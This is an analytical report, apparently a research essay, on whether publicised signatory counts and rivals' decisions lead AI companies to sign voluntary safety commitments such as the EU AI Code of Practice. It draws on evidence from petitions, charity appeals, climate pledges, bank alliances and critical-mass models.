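Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* comes closest, of all the announcements in the three sequences, to saying directly that other companies influenced the decision to sign. Google wrote that it would "join several other companies, including U.S. model providers, in signing", and that it was signing in the hope that the code would promote Europeans' access to secure, advanced AI tools.

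Google also said it worried that the code departed from EU copyright law, could slow approvals and might force companies to expose trade secrets. In the earlier model of companies relying on one another's legal reviews, a company would sign against its own lawyers' advice once signatures outnumbered refusals by two. Google had seen "several" companies agree and one prominent company refuse, so that model would predict its reluctant signature.

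However, the model doesn't fit Google's position very well. Google had commented on earlier drafts and could say exactly which provisions it disliked. It also thought the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first. Google knew the text well enough that it probably didn't need OpenAI's signature to judge whether the terms were tolerable.

The legal timetable is a simpler explanation for the date. Google announced its decision 20 days after the Commission published the code and two days before 1 August. Kroet, in *Google will sign up to EU’s AI Code despite concerns*, linked the decision to the legal duties about to begin and the greater legal certainty signatories could expect. A company with Google's objections would have had good reason to use most of the available time and then sign, whatever its rivals did.

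Google may have mentioned the other signatories mainly to make its decision easier to defend. According to Bertuzzi, the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so Google would have benefited from pointing out that other American developers had accepted the same terms. Meta had similarly defended its refusal by citing European companies that shared its concerns.

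A weaker form of influence would fit both the statement and the deadline. By agreeing to sign, OpenAI and others may have made it less awkward for Google to do the same, since it would not be the only American company to accept rules that Washington disliked. They may also have reduced what Google could gain by refusing, since the Commission might have felt more pressure to change the code if every major American developer had stayed out.

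An internal memo that made Google's signature conditional on OpenAI's would be good evidence that OpenAI's decision influenced Google's. A memo from early July recommending that Google sign by the end of the month, without mentioning rivals, would suggest that Google signed for the legal benefits.

### A list that grew and then shrank

After 1 August 2025, any company considering the code could see who had signed, so the published count could have influenced later decisions. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories, in addition to xAI. The first list had about 26 names, which implies that at least about two companies joined in eight months.

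By 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed only 21 signatories, again with xAI listed separately. Eight names were no longer on the list: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta had been added.

The pace of signing fits a deadline much better than a bandwagon effect. About 26 companies signed in the three weeks after publication, but a comparison of the later lists shows only around three additions in the following 13 months. Other companies could have joined and left between those lists without appearing on either. Signing may also have slowed because most of the willing companies signed at once, leaving few others to recruit. But the lists show no sign that 26 public names made the remaining companies noticeably more willing to sign.

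The Commission does not explain on its page why the eight names disappeared. Signatories may withdraw at any time, so some may have decided that the code was too much work. The Commission may also have concluded that some didn't qualify, since only current or potential providers of general-purpose models can sign. Others may have closed or changed their names. The EU began enforcing the Act's rules on AI models in 2026, which could have led the companies or the Commission to reconsider who belonged on the list.

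A company can also disappear from the page without withdrawing. The Commission said it would publish the names of "those signatories that agree" to it, so the published count covers only companies that signed and agreed to be named. A company that wanted only the legal benefits could have signed and stayed off the page.

None of the eight was a major developer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on both lists, so the signatories most likely to matter to a frontier lab stayed the same while the total fell by a quarter. This is close to the comparison needed to separate the effect of how many companies sign from the effect of which ones do. Meta stayed out when the total rose to 28, xAI did not extend its signature to the other two chapters, and no leading developer left when the total fell to 21.

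This comparison is limited. The difference was only seven small companies, the legal benefits stayed the same throughout, and Meta had already stated strong objections to the text. Some companies may not have noticed the change. The comparison still suggests that a sponsor trying to win over a frontier lab shouldn't expect much from adding small signatories.

The departures also give little reason to think that weak signatories drive out careful ones, since all the leading developers stayed while the eight small companies were on the list. The newer European Commission page mentions a Signatory Taskforce, in which signatories and the EU's AI Office discuss how to apply the code consistently. A large developer may value that access to the AI Office enough to ignore who else has signed.

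### What staying out cost Meta

Meta was the only large American technology company that had announced a refusal when Google agreed to sign. But eight of the other 15 companies that signed the White House commitments are also missing from the European list of September 2026: Inflection, Adobe, Apple, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

| White House group | Companies | On the European list in September 2026 |
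|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 5 |
| September 2023 | 8 | 2 |
| July 2024 | 1 | 0 |

Some of these companies may not offer general-purpose models in Europe, or may have signed without agreeing to be named, so they may not all be holdouts. Meta attracted attention partly because it announced its refusal to sign. A company considering a refusal might conclude that it can avoid most of the damage to its reputation by saying nothing.

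The legal consequences of refusing to sign are hard to observe. The Commission warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and access to their models, but neither the Commission nor the companies have much reason to publish these requests. Meta must still comply with the Act, so it may be doing much of the same work as a signatory and spending more on lawyers to demonstrate compliance. A fine could reveal some of the consequences, but it would penalize breaking the law rather than declining to sign.

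Meta's refusal to sign the European code does not seem to have seriously damaged its credibility with other developers on voluntary commitments. Fourteen months later, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all signatories of the code, signed the White House Accord that Meta's chief executive had drafted. They would probably have been less willing to sign it if the refusal had made them seriously doubt Meta's credibility.

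This does not rule out losses elsewhere. European business customers might have chosen a signatory's model because it carried less legal risk, and some safety researchers might have preferred to work for a signatory. To detect such effects, a researcher would have to compare how Meta's European sales and recruitment changed after July 2025 with how they changed at similar companies that signed, and account for other changes in the market. Meta also had something to gain from refusing to sign, since the American government was criticizing the code.

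### Evidence from each sequence

| Sequence | Evidence for influence | Rival explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July to September 2023 | Eight companies joined within 53 days, and Nvidia named the earlier signatories | A second White House meeting, a reworded text, and legislation and an executive order in preparation | Influence is possible, but the government's role is better documented |
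| White House, Apple in July 2024 | Its main competitors had already signed | Its first major generative AI launch the month before | The launch best explains the timing; the list may have shaped expectations |
| Seoul, May 2024 to February 2025 | Four companies joined after the first 16 | Government recruitment, earlier promises and preparations for the Paris summit | Too little is known about the four later decisions to tell |
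| European code, July 2025 | Google mentioned other American signatories | Legal benefits and the request to sign before 1 August | No effect of the published count, which did not yet exist; some influence from rivals' announcements is possible |
| European code, August 2025 to September 2026 | A few companies joined after the list became public | The continuing legal benefits | No visible effect of the count on major holdouts |

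## What studies of other pledges and petitions have measured

In experiments with petitions, songs and charity appeals, researchers show different numbers to people chosen at random, so any difference in behavior larger than chance would produce must come from the numbers. Companies are harder to experiment on. For example, researchers can't test whether Google would still have signed in the summer of 2025 if the list of European signatories had been shorter. The best studies of companies rely instead on outcomes decided almost by chance, such as a close shareholder vote.

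### Petitions with seven signatures and with a million

The experiment most similar to publishing a signatory count used petitions. Margetts, John and colleagues (2011), in *Social information and political participation on the internet*, asked 668 people to consider six petitions on international issues, such as banning cluster bombs. A control group of 173 saw no signature totals. The other 495 saw two petitions with fewer than 100 signatures, two with more than a million and two with a number in between. All the totals were real, because the researchers had found several petitions on each issue with very different numbers of signatures. For the cluster bomb petition, people in this second group saw a total of 7, 330,000 or 1.2 million.

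| Total shown | Share of petitions that people agreed to sign |
|---|---|
| None | 61.5% |
| Under 100 | 60.6% |
| 100 to 1 million | 63.4% |
| Over 1 million | 66.7% |

Only the last group differed from the control group by more than chance could easily explain. Raising the total beyond a million had no detectable further effect. The researchers concluded that this was weak evidence for a bandwagon effect, which should have kept growing as the numbers rose.

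Participants could also give 20 pence of their participation fee to each cause, but none of the signature totals had a significant effect on donations. A large total therefore made people somewhat more willing to sign but not measurably more willing to donate. This may be partly because everyone decided whether to sign before deciding whether to donate, and some may have felt that signing was enough.

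The study tested three ranges of totals and two kinds of behavior, so its one significant result could be luck. But a pilot with 47 people had already pointed to the million mark, so the researchers did not pick it after seeing the main results. A more serious limitation is that participants only stated their willingness to sign, by entering their names and addresses, and the researchers submitted no signatures.

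Every AI safety list discussed so far would fall in the experiment's lowest range, where the total made no difference. A count of 20 might still influence a lab, because the lab can compare it with the two dozen or so companies it thinks of as its industry. The experiment's participants did not know how many people might have signed, so the results are better evidence about totals that readers can't compare with the number of potential signatories.

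### When a visible total moves signatures around

In March 2012, the British government's petition website began to display the six petitions that had gained the most signatures in the past hour. The officials responsible expected this to bring in more signatures without changing which petitions people signed. *How digital design shapes political participation* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2018) used hourly records of 19,789 petitions and found that the display changed which petitions people signed but did not increase the total number of signatures.

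The total number of signatures per day did not rise, but signatures became more concentrated on the leading petitions. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every petition has the same number of signatures and approaches 1 when one petition has nearly all of them, rose from 0.85 to 0.92. Some visitors apparently came to the site looking for something to sign and chose from the petitions at the top.

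This study has no control group because the whole site changed at once, and activity was already declining after the site's launch the previous year. Comparing petitions by position provides a further check, since a general decline in activity can't explain a difference between petitions shown at the same time. Relative to its own recent average, the petition in first place gained roughly 4 to 11 more signatures an hour than the one in second place.

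AI companies also have several lists to choose from, and a sponsor could make the same mistake as the British officials. Suppose a company plans to sign one set of commitments this year and picks the Paris Call over the White House Accord because the Paris Call has more names. The count would have influenced its choice of list, but the company would have signed one anyway. To find out whether counts raise overall participation, a researcher would have to count the companies that signed at least one list, not just those on the most successful one.

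### Eight histories of the same songs

Small early differences in popularity can also grow. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts created a website in the mid-2000s where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided among eight "worlds", each starting with no downloads, and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

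In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who saw no counts. The most popular songs also differed between worlds, even though each world had the same songs and a similar audience. Songs that people liked when choosing independently rarely did very badly, and songs they disliked rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Both the gap in popularity and the differences between worlds were larger in a second version of the experiment, which ranked the songs by downloads instead of scattering them across the page.

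In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers reversed the true popularity rankings, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports that for most songs the false popularity became real over time. This is strong evidence that a number can influence choices by itself, because the songs had not earned their apparent popularity.

Researchers could compare outcomes across the eight worlds, but they can observe only one history of AI commitments. The White House list had 15 names by September 2023. If two of the first seven companies had hesitated, it might have ended up with 20 names or with 5. The length of a list could therefore depend more on early luck than on the quality of its text.

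However, listeners can download several songs for free, and the site's users were mostly teenagers recruited from a teen website. These users relied on the counts to decide which unfamiliar songs to spend a few minutes on. A frontier lab deciding whether to sign the European code already knows that the code exists and can pay lawyers to read all of it.

### Donors who learn that others have given

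Charity experiments come a little closer to a commitment that requires sacrifice, because participants spend their own money. For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 Florida households on behalf of a new university research center. Each letter asked for help to buy a $3,000 computer and said the center had already raised 10, 33 or 67 percent of the cost.

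| Share already raised | Households that gave | Average gift | Total from 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | $15.42 | $581 |
| 33% | 6.4% | $26.12 | $1,668 |
| 67% | 8.2% | $39.87 | $3,260 |

Households that received the 67 percent letter were more than twice as likely to give as those that received the 10 percent letter, and their gifts were larger. This is the largest effect on participation in any of these experiments. It is also the hardest to attribute to a count, because the letters did not say how many people had given, and a single donor could have provided the first $2,000.

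A gift of the same size also covers more of the remaining gap when more money has already been raised. With $1,000 left to raise, $40 covers 4 percent of the gap, whereas with $2,700 left it covers 1.5 percent. Half of the letters promised a refund if the appeal failed, and the money already raised had much the same effect in those letters. This makes it less convincing that donors gave because success seemed more likely and they were less afraid of wasting their money. List and Lucking-Reiley suggest that donors may instead have taken the early money as a sign that the center was worth supporting.

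List and Lucking-Reiley expected donations to fall if the share already raised approached 100 percent, since new donors would have little left to contribute. Their experiment stopped well short of that point, so it does not show whether this happens. Free-riding on a nearly complete AI agreement would follow the same logic.

Each semester, every student at the University of Zurich decides whether to give 7 Swiss francs to one student fund and 5 to another (about $7 in total). For *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*, Frey and Meier told 1,000 students that 64 percent of students had contributed and another 1,000 that 46 percent had. Both figures were true; the first came from a recent semester and the second was a ten-year average.

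Among students who saw the higher figure, 77.0 percent gave to at least one fund, compared with 74.7 percent of those who saw the lower one. This gap of 2.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance, but when Frey and Meier took each student's past giving into account, the estimated gap rose to 4.6 points and became statistically significant. Most of the effect came from students who had sometimes given, while those who had always or never given hardly reacted. If companies are similar, a higher signatory count would have little effect on firm supporters or firm opponents of a text.

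Frey and Meier also asked a third group of students to guess how many others gave, and those who guessed higher were more likely to give themselves. If the higher guesses had caused the giving, raising a student's expectation from 46 to 64 percent would have raised the chance of giving by about 11.5 points, more than twice the effect that the experiment found. But people tend to assume that others are like them, so students who were inclined to give expected others to give too. An AI executive who wants to sign a commitment may likewise expect rivals to sign, so interviews or surveys could overstate the rivals' influence.

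Sponsors might also consider whether to publicize the signatories or the holdouts. In *Does framing matter for conditional cooperation?*, Meier (2006) compared students who were told how many others gave with students who were told the equivalent number who did not. Both groups tended to follow the majority, but the tendency was weaker among students told how many had not given. The non-givers were anonymous, so the experiment does not test the pressure on a company named in a newspaper as a holdout.

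Large donors may behave differently from students and households. In *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers*, Levin, Levitt and List ran an experiment with more than 5,000 wealthy potential donors to a university. Unlike typical small donors, these donors changed how much they gave but not whether they gave, and often only after a delay. Signs that a program was of high quality influenced them. Since wealthy individuals already respond differently from ordinary households, it would be risky to assume that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars responds as those households do.

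### Narrow votes and copying among competitors

None of these experiments involves companies, and a sponsor can't easily assign rivals at random to sign or refuse. Close shareholder votes offer a substitute for random assignment. Shareholders sometimes propose that a company adopt a social or environmental practice, and a few of these proposals pass or fail by a very small margin.

Liang and Teo (2021), in *Peer Effects of Commitment to ESG Goals* (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance), explain why close shareholder votes are useful for studying peer effects. A company where a proposal wins 50.5 percent of the vote is probably much like one where a similar proposal wins 49.5 percent, and their competitors are probably alike too. Government pressure or public opinion should therefore affect both sets of competitors about equally. The main difference is that one set has a rival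 whose shareholders approved the practice.

For example, suppose that after the vote 18 percent of the first company's competitors adopt the practice, compared with 10 percent of the second company's. The 10 percent reflects companies that would have adopted it anyway, including under pressure from officials. The remaining 8 points are the estimated effect of the rival's vote. A researcher would need many votes, because with only a few, the two sets of competitors could differ by chance.

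*Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility* applies this method and provides some of the best evidence for a race to the top. When a proposal narrowly passed and the company carried it out, its competitors adopted similar practices, a change that Liang and Teo date to the following year. Competition seems to have been part of the reason, since competitors that would have had more difficulty catching up lost more market value around the time of the vote.

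Whether the result applies to a list of signatories is less clear. The competitors responded to the actions of one identifiable rival, and the study measured changes in their practices. An AI lab might likewise change its practices in response to a rival's new testing program without signing the commitment that led to it. The method also captures all the effects of a successful vote. Investors who had won at one company might have taken the same demand to its competitors, who would then be responding to investors and not directly to their rival.

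*Green links* (2024) finds that reductions in one company's carbon intensity, the emissions it produces relative to its size, led to reductions at its competitors. One test uses environmental regulation in particular countries. If a new law makes one company cut emissions and a competitor not subject to the law also cuts emissions, the law's direct effect can't explain the competitor's decision. Another test looks at pairs of companies in years when they had no active relationship and so should not have influenced each other.

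The apparent effect between customers and suppliers disappeared or became unreliable once the researchers allowed for industry trends and applied their tests. This makes the result for competitors more credible, because the tests were evidently strict enough to reject some patterns. It also supports the earlier suspicion that a lab would give more attention to its closest rival than to a supplier or small customer on the same list.

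### How climate pledges spread

Climate pledges are more like AI commitments, since companies make them publicly and the number of pledges is easy to track. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) reports that by 2019, 70 of 1,972 large companies had promised to reach net zero emissions, and by 2024, 1,236 had. Net zero means that removals from the atmosphere balance a company's remaining greenhouse gas emissions.

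Common causes, rather than companies following one another, could explain the rise from 4 to 63 percent in five years. A United Nations scientific panel reported in 2018 that limiting warming to 1.5°C would broadly require net zero carbon dioxide emissions by mid-century. Governments then adopted net zero targets, and major investors began asking companies to do the same.

The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether companies' climate targets are consistent with climate science, also grew quickly. It began in 2014, had more than 50 companies by the end of 2015, and attracted over 300 new ones in both 2019 and 2020. *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) studied which companies joined the initiative or reported targets to CDP, which collects companies' environmental data. Those that committed tended to have lower emissions already, and the paper says such campaigns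 succeeded in "drawing in the willing". Pressure from large institutional investors also made commitment more likely.

Responsible Care, by contrast, attracted the dirtier chemical firms. One possible reason is that a science-based target commits a company to a measurable reduction, which is expensive for a heavy polluter, while Responsible Care let each firm choose its own goals. If so, an AI commitment with strict, measurable terms should attract labs that already comply, and its signatory count would rise quickly until all of those labs had signed.

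Government pressure had inconsistent effects. Before the Paris climate agreement of 2015, companies were more likely to commit in countries that had announced provisional national targets. After the agreement, they were less likely to commit where the government had made a formal commitment. Bolton and Kacperczyk suggest that companies in those countries felt less need to make their own promises. Government action can therefore be a common cause of signatures at one stage but discourage companies from signing at another.

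Dietz and Hastreiter compared companies before and after their pledges with similar companies that had not made one. Emissions did not fall sharply in the few years after a pledge, although the estimates are consistent with a gradual decline. Companies that pledged improved some of their more demanding management practices, often starting shortly before the announcement. On basic practices, companies without a pledge were catching up. The study did not measure whether companies copied one another's pledges.

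A count of pledges would not capture their influence on companies that copied the pledging companies without making a pledge themselves. If the improvements begin before the pledge, a researcher who measures changes from the day of the announcement will misestimate the pledge's effect.

### Banks that left together

Voluntary commitments can also lose members, and exits may spread as entries are supposed to. The most prominent example is the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to bring the emissions connected with their lending and investment to net zero by 2050. It started with 43 banks in April 2021 and had more than 140 by late 2024.

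| Date | Banks leaving |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs |
| 20 December 2024 | Wells Fargo |
| 31 December 2024 | Citigroup, Bank of America |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley |
| 7 January 2025 | JPMorgan Chase |
| 17 January 2025 | Four large Canadian banks |
| March 2025 | Several large Japanese banks |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays, UBS |

The six largest American banks all left within 32 days. In October 2025 the alliance closed, although more than 100 banks were still members.

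The order of departures looks like banks following their close competitors, first in the United States and then abroad. But the six American banks also faced the same political pressure. In October 2022, Republican attorneys general from 19 states had opened an investigation into their involvement with the alliance. The first of the six left a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024.

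The six banks stayed for more than two years after the investigation began, so state pressure at its 2022 level was not enough to drive them out. The election may have convinced all six that the pressure would grow, in which case each would have left regardless of the others. Or it may have convinced only Goldman Sachs, whose departure then made it easier for the next bank to leave. Both explanations predict a rush of exits in December and January.

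The pressure on each bank could also have depended on how many others remained, as in the earlier example of the European Commission's inquiries. JPMorgan Chase, as the last of the six, would have been the obvious target. A bank in that position might leave because the others had left, even if its only concern was politics. Peer influence and political pressure would then act together, and no analysis of the dates could separate their effects.

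The later exits don't show whether banks left because their competitors did or because of political pressure in the United States. HSBC, Barclays and UBS are based in Europe, where governments were friendlier to climate targets, but all three do substantial business in the United States. They left after the Net-Zero Banking Alliance relaxed its requirements in April 2025, so the burden of meeting those requirements probably doesn't explain the timing. A better test would be whether banks with almost no American business left after close competitors did. If many had, influence would be the likelier explanation. Most of the banks that stayed were smaller or less exposed to the United States, but they also competed less with those that left, so either explanation could account for their staying.

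The alliance kept most of its members but closed after losing many of the largest, whereas the European AI code lost only small signatories and continued. Which members left seems to have mattered more than how many left.

### What carries over to AI developers

The studies that measure participation or practices differ in what people saw and in how much joining cost them.

| Study | What the deciders saw | Who decided | What joining cost | Result |
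|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margetts and colleagues | Total signatures | 668 people | Entering a name and address | 5.2 points more signing, only above a million |
| Hale and colleagues | Totals and a ranking | Visitors to a national website | Filling in a short form | No overall rise, but more concentration |
| Salganik and colleagues | Total downloads | 14,341 people | Almost nothing | Popular songs gained more |
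| List and Lucking-Reiley | Share of a goal already raised | 3,000 households | A gift, averaging $15 to $40 | Giving rose from 3.7% to 8.2% |
| Frey and Meier | Share of students who gave | About 2,000 students | Up to about $7 | 2.3 points more, or 4.6 allowing for past giving |
| *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility* | A particular rival's decision | Competing companies | Changing company practices | Rivals adopted similar practices |
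| *Green links* | Particular competitors' performance | Competing companies | Cutting emissions | Competitors improved too |

The evidence on totals and shares comes from studies of individuals, while the convincing evidence on companies concerns the influence of particular competitors. No study varied a published total and observed how companies responded. A sponsor who cites the petition experiment to justify announcing a higher count therefore assumes that companies react to totals as individuals do. The company studies give more support to recruiting a lab's closest rival as a way to persuade that lab to join.

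The small number of companies deciding whether to sign also limits what a study could detect. Suppose a higher count had the same effect on AI companies as the million-signature petitions had on individuals, raising the share that signed from 61.5 to 66.7 percent. Among ten undecided companies, that would add about half a signature on average. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a researcher would need about 1,300 companies in each of two groups. There are far fewer frontier labs than that, so even a perfect experiment on all of them could reliably detect only a much larger effect.

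The petition experiment suggests that a large total encourages people more when the act demands little of them, although a 20 pence donation is a modest test of this. Signing an AI commitment can demand a little or a lot. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul had failed to publish the safety framework they had promised, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai). For companies that sign without doing the work, signing may take about as little effort as signing a petition, and a longer list might well encourage them. The experiments provide much less evidence about a lab that expects the commitment to make it hold back a profitable model.

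No published study appears to have measured how a signatory count affects AI developers' decisions to sign. The closest research on AI companies covers what they did after signing. Wang and colleagues, for instance, scored White House signatories on their disclosures but did not investigate why the companies had signed.

A sponsor could test the effect of signatory counts with a commitment open to thousands of organizations, as the European code on labeling AI-generated content may be. It could send every eligible organization the same invitation on the same day, but add for a randomly chosen half that more than 180 others had signed. Any difference in response between the two halves, beyond what chance would explain, would be the effect of the count on organizations of that kind. Most of them would be small users of AI, though, so the result might not apply to frontier labs, which would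 probably already know who had signed.

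## Why a few labs differ from a platform with many users

A video-calling service is useless to its only subscriber and becomes more useful with each person who joins. The company launching it therefore has the same first-mover, or chicken-and-egg, problem as the sponsor of a commitment that companies will sign only after others have. Advertising a large or growing membership, as new services do, makes sense when there are a million potential users, but there are easier ways to get started with six labs.

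### Critical mass

Rohlfs (1974), in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*, worked out when such a service would grow and when it would collapse. In his main example, people differ in what they would pay if everyone else subscribed, with the amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100 (dollars, say). What they will actually pay falls in proportion to the share of people who subscribe. Someone who would pay $80 for a service that everybody has would pay $40 if only half did. If the company charges $16, the results are as follows:

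| Share that subscribes now | Share that finds it worth $16 |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0% |
| 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 36% |
| 36% | 56% |
| 56% | 71% |
| 80% | 80% |

With 18 percent subscribed, some people decide the service isn't worth its price and leave. Their leaving makes it worse for the others, and eventually nobody remains. With 25 percent subscribed, new subscribers attract others until the share reaches 80 percent. The critical mass, the level of participation above which growth sustains itself, is 20 percent. It would be 10 percent if the company charged $9 and 30 percent if it charged $21. By analogy, a burdensome commitment would need more early signatures than an easy one before it could grow unaided.

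A service can fail even though most people would want it. Schmalensee (2011) points out in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, a guide to Rohlfs's paper, that the service in this example always collapses at any price above $25, although three-quarters of the population would pay more than that if everyone subscribed. Rohlfs considered two remedies, free service for a carefully chosen group and a low introductory price that rises later. He warned that promotion costs, though temporary, could be ruinous. Many businesses also have to attract two groups at once. A payment card, for example, needs both shoppers and shops. Evans and Schmalensee (2010) conclude in *Failure to Launch* that such a business must sign up enough of both groups to launch successfully.

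Publicizing user numbers can discourage people from joining a platform that is below critical mass. Boudreau's *Promoting Platform Takeoff and Self-Fulfilling Expectations* (2021) reports an experiment that invited 16,349 students and graduates of an American university to join a new website for designing internet-connected products. About 5 percent joined. Some invitations, chosen at random, included a forecast of how many users the site would have that year. Invitations that forecast 2,500 users attracted fewer people than invitations with no forecast.

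Other invitations disclosed how many people had already joined. On average this made no detectable difference, but low totals seemed to do worse than giving no total, and totals above 1,000 somewhat better. The true total rose during the 60-day campaign, so comparing high and low totals also means comparing different dates. Still, the manager of a new platform might reasonably withhold an early count, while the sponsor of a list of six famous names has less reason to, because readers will look at the names.

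### A crowd of a hundred

People also differ in how many others they need to see act before they act themselves. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that small differences of this kind can have very large effects. In his main example, a hundred people stand in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all hundred are rioting.

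If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Similarly, a sponsor with one signature could be one company away from a full list and be unable to tell from the count alone.

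Chance can produce the same gap. If the thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common in a large city and crowds of 100 form at random, about half the crowds will have no rioters or only one. Some have nobody willing to start, and others have one person who starts but nobody with a threshold of 1. Real crowds may be less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the outcome less sensitive to such gaps, presumably because someone occasionally joins early and fills one.

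The stalled riot could also spread if the two people with a threshold of 2 agreed to join together. Each would see the first rioter and the other, and everyone else would then follow. But the two are strangers, and they would have to find each other among 99 bystanders, who form 4,851 possible pairs.

### Six labs

If there are instead six labs, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5, the first lab signs on its own and the next three follow in turn. The last two each need to see five other signatures but see only four, so the list stops growing.

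Only two labs have yet to sign. If they agree to sign together, each can count the four existing signatures plus the other's, and five is enough for both to join, which completes the list. They can arrange this in one conversation, whereas a platform might need subsidies and months of advertising to bring in enough users. A sponsor would achieve nothing by publicizing the current total of four, because both labs already know it and it is too low for them.

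Rohlfs assumed in his model that people could not arrange to subscribe together. He thought this mattered little when each person needed many others to join, but said the assumption would need rethinking if a person's decision depended on a few main contacts. That second case fits frontier labs much better than it fits telephone customers.

The conversation works only because these two labs want to sign. In the earlier free-riding example, four of six labs also signed, but the other two gained more by staying out, and a conversation would not have changed their minds. The published count is four in both cases, so to tell them apart, a sponsor can ask each holdout whether it would sign if the other did. The answers aren't fully reliable, since a lab that never intends to sign may claim to be waiting for a rival.

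### Refusals, names and wording

Each of the six labs can also prevent others from signing by refusing to sign itself. The table shows how many labs sign if one refuses unconditionally, even if the other five can make agreements among themselves.

| Threshold of the lab that refuses | Number of labs that sign |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

If the lab with a threshold of 0 refuses, none of the other five will join. The two most demanding labs need five others and could have at most four. Without those two, the lab with a threshold of 3 could have at most two others, and its absence rules out the next lab in turn. On a platform with a million users, somebody else can usually replace one person who declines.

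The danger is greater if the labs are waiting for a particular company. If four labs will each sign only if the market leader does, its refusal would stop all four, however many smaller companies signed. But a prominent refusal doesn't always stop others. Most of Meta's main competitors signed the European code even though Meta refused, probably because of the legal benefits.

Granovetter's model allows some people's choices to count more than others'. In his example, 48 of 100 people have joined a riot, and a bystander will join once the share reaches 50 percent. The bystander knows 20 of the 100, 15 of whom are rioting, and gives each of the 20 twice the weight of a stranger. His weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so he joins. Similarly, a lab could give extra weight to its closest rival's choice.

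Labs can also ask for edits to a commitment before it becomes public, as they could when they received Zuckerberg's draft of the White House Accord, whereas telephone customers usually can't rewrite their contracts. If softer wording lowered the threshold of one of the last two labs from 5 to 4, that lab would sign, and the other would then see five signatures and sign as well. The final count would be six, the same as after a phone call between the two labs, but the commitment would be weaker.

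Averages are also much less useful for a group this small. If each of a million people independently has a 30 percent chance of joining a platform, the share that joins will almost certainly fall between 29.8 and 30.2 percent. If each of six labs has the same independent chance of signing, there is a 12 percent chance that none signs and a 7 percent chance that at least four do. A sponsor dealing with six labs therefore needs to know what each of them wants and can't plan around the average, as a platform can.

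### Why small groups can act without a crowd

The economist Mancur Olson gave a general reason to expect this difference in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When many people share a benefit, each person's contribution is too small to notice, so each is inclined to free-ride. In a small group, one member may gain enough to provide the benefit alone, or members may notice who is contributing and respond.

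Suppose a safety measure costs a lab $1 million and saves the industry $3 million, which the labs share in proportion to their size. A lab with half the market gains $1.5 million and would take the measure alone. In an industry of ten equal labs, each would gain only $300,000, so none would act alone. Olson also observed that the largest member of a small group tends to bear an unfair share of the burden because the smaller members can rely on it. A dominant lab that signs first may therefore be acting in its own interest, and smaller labs may not follow.

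Thomas Schelling, another economist, studied situations in which people's choices depend on how many others make the same one. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists applause, jaywalking and bank runs among the examples. He also asked how large a group must be for its members to gain by cooperating when nobody else does. In the earlier example, where a lab that shows restraint loses 1 unit and every lab gains 0.3, the smallest such group is four labs. If one person's restraint gave each member of a large population only 0.00001 units for the same loss, the group would need 100,001 people. Four executives can reach an agreement in a single meeting, as the signatories of the Accord nearly did.

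The smallest workable group also depends on who is in it, so a commitment can be worth more to two signatories than to four. Suppose each lab gives up 1 unit by restraining itself. Restraint by either of the two leading labs is worth 0.8 units to every lab, while restraint by a small developer is worth 0.1. The two leaders would each gain 0.6 by acting together (0.8 + 0.8 − 1), while four small developers would each lose 0.6 (4 × 0.1 − 1).

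### Commitments that need other members

Some commitments are worth little to a lab unless other labs make them too. The clearest example is sharing reports of incidents, such as a model escaping from a test environment. Suppose there are six labs, each member reports three incidents a year, and each report is worth 1 unit to every other member. Each member also loses 5 units through staff time and possible embarrassment. A lab that joins would have a net loss of 2 units if there is one other member, but a net gain of 1 if there are two. No lab would join first, but if three joined together, the other three would have good reason to follow, and each lab would then gain 10 units. Free-riding isn't a problem as long as only members receive the reports.

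| Promise | Value to a lab that signs alone | Effect of more signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Testing its own models | Fewer accidents | Somewhat cheaper tests |
| Following the European code | An easier way to prove compliance | Little change in the legal benefit |
| Sharing incident reports with members | None | More reports for every member |
| Slowing development | Usually less than the cost | Lower risk for everyone, including non-members |

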